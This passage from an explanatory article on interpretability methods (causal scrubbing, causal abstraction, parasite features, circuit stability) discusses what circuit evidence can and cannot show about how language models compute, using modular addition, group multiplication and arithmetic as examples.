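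Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than faithfulness because it also disturbs the parts inside the circuit. But its score is still an average, so it can be high even if the explanation fails on rare inputs. As with circuits, it is better to compare the scrubbed outputs with the model's own outputs than with the right answers, because an explanation would score higher against the right answers if it left out the causes of the model's mistakes.

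### Modular addition: clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda and colleagues showed that some small networks do this by treating each number as an angle, adding the two angles and converting the sum back to a number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and shows that other networks trained on the same task use a different one, called Pizza.

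In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles directly. For points at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a circle of radius 1,

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha) + (\cos\beta, \sin\beta)\big] = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The average lies on a line at half the total angle, so the network can work out the answer from it. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, the average is at the centre and contains no information about the sum. A network can compensate by running several copies of Pizza that arrange the numbers differently round the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks often run several imperfect copies in parallel.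 It also found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed.

Clock and Pizza networks can both have faithful circuits for the same task, so a faithfulness score would not show which algorithm a network uses. The formula suggests checking the margin of the right answer, which in a Pizza network should depend on the difference between the two numbers as well as on their sum. If a Pizza network makes mistakes, they should be more common for pairs whose averages lie near the centre in several copies at once, a weakness the Clock algorithm does not have.

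*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more general algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact version identifies a number from its remainders, so 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, a group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. Other groups respond at different spacings, and together the groups single out one number.

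These accounts are compatible, because a network can carry out the general algorithm by either method. Which algorithm it runs therefore has more than one right answer, depending on the level of detail. Predicting which sums will be hard for a network requires the more detailed answer.

### Group multiplication: three accounts of the same networks

Researchers have given three successive accounts of small networks that combine two rearrangements of objects into one. The accounts disagree about which algorithm the networks run, though much of what they report about individual neurons is true.

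In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda noticed that each neuron's weights come from a single way of writing the rearrangements as matrices. They proposed that the network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer that best fits the product. But they did not work out how the neurons multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in 2024 and came to a different conclusion. They found that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike. For five objects, one set might contain the 24 rearrangements, out of 120, that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the right answer is in the set. Otherwise the neuron can become active and favour answers outside the set. This explanation doesn't rule out that the inputs also nearly cancel for many answers outside the set, in which case the network would do badly.

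Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. In their account, the neurons use a small set of points, which each rearrangement of the objects shuffles. For five objects, the simplest set has five points, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. The sum of these neurons' outputs gives each candidate answer a score that depends only on how that answer differs from the right one.

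The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The common kind needs 25 neurons because its smallest set has five points, while the rarer kind needs 100 because its smallest set has at least ten. This is good evidence for the account because the earlier study had already measured the frequencies.

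Wu, Jaburi and colleagues find that both earlier observations hold in every network they examined. They also prove that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when those weights fit the new account. The earlier accounts did not describe how the neurons combine, but the new account fits only about half of the networks. Ordinary interventions would not have settled the dispute.

### With an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm fits

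Causal abstraction depends on the map between the network and the algorithm, and a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

The proof uses two properties of networks and depends very little on how a network computes its answers. The first is that different inputs lead to different internal states, so a complicated map can identify the input from the state and calculate what the algorithm's variable should be. The second is that for every possible answer, some state makes the network give it. After a swap, the map can therefore produce a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

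The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but we can apply it to an imperfect network by defining the task as giving the network's own answers, mistakes included. The network solves that task perfectly, so the theorem covers every algorithm that gives the same answers, whatever its intermediate steps.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". With a flexible map, every swap gave the predicted name even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The algorithm could also be fitted, less accurately, to the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn IOI. In the largest model, which begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps,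 one flexible map gave near-perfect results at every checkpoint. With a rotation, the results roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

### Restricting the map

The natural response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Later parts of the network can easily read a value that lies along a fixed direction, so a variable stored this way is at least available to them. Rotations are also much less flexible than arbitrary maps, which makes it harder to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

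A search limited to rotations may miss some variables, because networks may not store every variable along a direction. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored an algorithm's variable non-linearly, but a search limited to rotations would be poorly suited to finding one. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a simple map may miss the real algorithm and a complicated map may fit an algorithm the model does not run. They know of no principled way to choose how complicated the map should be.

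Testing the map on new inputs is another useful check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy was low. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. However, some of their other flexible maps did work on test data similar to the training data.

An imperfect model's own accuracy gives another check. If a model answers 70% of inputs correctly without intervention but gives the algorithm's answer after 95% of swaps, the map has probably supplied some of the missing ability. Sutter and colleagues found that even when the map was a rotation, accuracy after swaps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy without them.

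Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map connects the two, even a very complicated one, because such a map would in principle let people control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should help people predict what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to do so. This argument is persuasive, but it means that successful swaps can't show that an explanation is good without further tests on new inputs.

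### Variables that the model does not use

Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a map joins two unrelated directions so that they look like one variable. Its example is a rule that no English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs ("the man is") and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman are").

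Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. One is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but no later part reads it. The other controls the verb, which is singular if the coordinate is negative and plural if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so take this coordinate to be −0.5 for each:

$$\text{man} = (-1,\ -0.5), \qquad \text{woman} = (1,\ -0.5)$$

We can now swap the two runs' values along the diagonal direction between the two coordinates. Moving the woman's value into the man's run adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives $(0,\ 0.5)$, so the verb becomes plural. Moving the man's value into the woman's run gives $(0,\ -1.5)$, so the verb stays singular. Both results fit the false rule, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

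The same thing seems to happen in a more plausible case. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. It might have a "carry" variable that records whether the units add up to more than 9. If it does, putting the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable, but an only slightly more flexible map could, and swaps using that map worked well.

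The researchers then removed the two directions the map had found. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed two random directions. So changing these directions can control the answer, but the model hardly needs them to add. The researchers note that other parts might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The direction that separated the inputs was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, a variable the model probably does use, the two directions could coincide.

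### Can a model have the right algorithm and still make mistakes?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the subject but might fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who knows nothing but might pass by cheating. The paper notes that researchers often question whether a language model's success shows competence, but seldom whether its failure shows a lack of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly notes that a system can do well using rules of thumb that would fail in a slightly different setting.

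Sometimes the obstacle is outside the method, such as the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't reply in the form a test requires but may still assign a higher probability to the right completion. In other cases the obstacle is inside the network, and circuits can help find it.

Researchers can justifiably claim that a model has the right algorithm but something interferes with it if they can find the algorithm's steps on inputs where the model fails, identify a separate part that overrides them, and restore the right answer by removing that part. The toy model from earlier sections meets these conditions, and the work on GPT-2 small's IOI errors comes fairly close to meeting them. Replacing information about the object usually restored the right name, but that experiment was done in the extended circuit and covered only errors that the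 added heads had recovered.

Removing parts is weaker evidence if the search chose them because removing them gives right answers. Pruning can create a method that the full model never used, as it did for the altered pronoun task. The interfering part should therefore be small, and researchers should have an independent reason to think it interferes. Removing it should also help on inputs the search did not use, and help more than removing random parts of the same size. Strengthening a sound part, as Rai and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL's heads for closing parentheses, shows that a useful mechanism is present but does not identify what was overriding it.

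In the 10-parameter network that ARC analysed, the errors come from coefficients that should be equal but differ slightly. There is no interfering part to remove, but it is still reasonable to say that the network has the right algorithm and carries it out imprecisely.

In other cases, describing a model as running the right algorithm only idealises it. Llama3-8B gets most sums right, but Nikankin and colleagues found many narrow rules that together produce an answer, and no general procedure for arithmetic. Saying that the model "knows how to add but slips" would suggest a procedure that nobody has found. The same problem arises whenever the only evidence for an algorithm is that its outputs closely match the model's. If an algorithm predicts 98% of a model's answers, the other 2% may be the model's mistakes, but they are also cases where the algorithm is wrong as an account of the model.

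Geiger and colleagues discuss this problem using a network that almost follows the algorithm for matching pairs but treats one mismatched pair as a match. The network can be described as following the algorithm but misrepresenting that pair or, more strictly, as implementing a slightly different algorithm with an exception built in. They suggest two reasons why the first, simpler description might still be better. It may predict more about how the network handles new inputs, and the network may belong to a larger system that treats its wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

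The first reason can justify using the simple algorithm as an approximation. The second applies only if there is some process of correction, which a trained model with fixed weights may lack. Neither explains why the network gets that one pair wrong, so an idealised account is of little use to someone studying the failures.

### What does a circuit predict about new inputs?

If a model uses one general method, its circuit should stay much the same across different versions of a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tests this on Gemma-2 2B by having it add two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun scored every edge for each of the 64 combinations of lengths, then compared how the edges ranked across combinations. The combinations fell into about five families, depending mainly on whether the first number was longer than, shorter than, or the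 same length as the second.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. The table gives some of the results.

| Digits in first number | Digits in second number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 7 | 22% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 6 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% |

The model is more than twice as accurate at adding two seven-digit numbers as at adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, even though the first task should be harder. When the two numbers differ in length, it is much more accurate if the longer one comes first. A general method for addition would produce neither result. Someone who saw only the model's accuracy on numbers of equal length would greatly overestimate its accuracy on numbers of different lengths.

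The circuits differ in roughly the places where accuracy changes, but this is a correlation. The scores may be noisier on sums that the model usually gets wrong, which would make the circuits look different even if the model used the same method. Sun also points out that two sets of edges can carry out the same algorithm, which comparing rankings would not detect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that different circuits carry out the same algorithm when copying rare and common words.

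A second test shows that stability is useful only if one knows when a circuit ought to change. Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated expressions such as "not True". Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, so it was a bad sign that Phi-1.5's circuits changed, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When an expression contains both "not" and "and", parentheses can change its value. The circuits changed here too, which was appropriate, and accuracy was much more stable.

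Sun also found that prompting two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sport, and their accuracy rose. Because the questions were grouped at random, the result mostly shows that circuits varied less from sample to sample, and is only weak evidence that the models had switched to a more general method.

Knowing which algorithm a network runs lets us predict its behavior on untested inputs, but only if the network converts those inputs into the values the algorithm needs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two faces match and also knows up from down. If the child has a general method for matching pairs, that method should work on arrows too. A network might instead have a separate method for each kind of object. Language models may do something similar with wording, since Wu, Tonin and Cevher found almost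 separate circuits for different forms of the same grammatical task.

The best test is therefore to predict, before running the model, how the proposed mechanism will behave on a new kind of input, including where it should fail. Checking a circuit only on the inputs used to find it does not test this. The account of the consistency heads passed such a test, because models missed errors that appeared in both a sum and the final answer, as the account implied they would.

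### Which conclusions does the evidence support?

The table sets out what different kinds of evidence allow one to say about a model, assuming that each experiment was done well.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit has a high average faithfulness score | These parts are enough for the average behaviour, with this ablation and these inputs | The model uses these parts in the same way, or the circuit explains its mistakes |
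| The circuit gives the model's answers, right and wrong, on new inputs | The circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes | The circuit reaches those answers by the same steps |
| Removing the parts from the full model disrupts the behaviour | The model relies on these parts | Each part has the role its name suggests |
| A head does what its name suggests when tested alone and on varied text | The head has that role | The heads together follow a named algorithm |
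| Swaps with a simple map give the predicted outputs on new inputs, and removing the variable disrupts the behaviour | The model uses a value that acts like the algorithm's variable | No other algorithm fits, or the model follows this one on every input |
| Swaps succeed only with a very flexible map | Some map connects the model and the algorithm | The algorithm explains how the model works |
| An algorithm matches most of the model's answers | The algorithm is a useful approximation | The model has the algorithm and the mismatches are slips |
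| Removing an independently identified part corrects mistakes on new inputs | The model has a sound method that this part was overriding | All of the model's mistakes have this cause |
| The account correctly predicts a new kind of failure | The account captures something that the model does beyond the original inputs | The account is complete |
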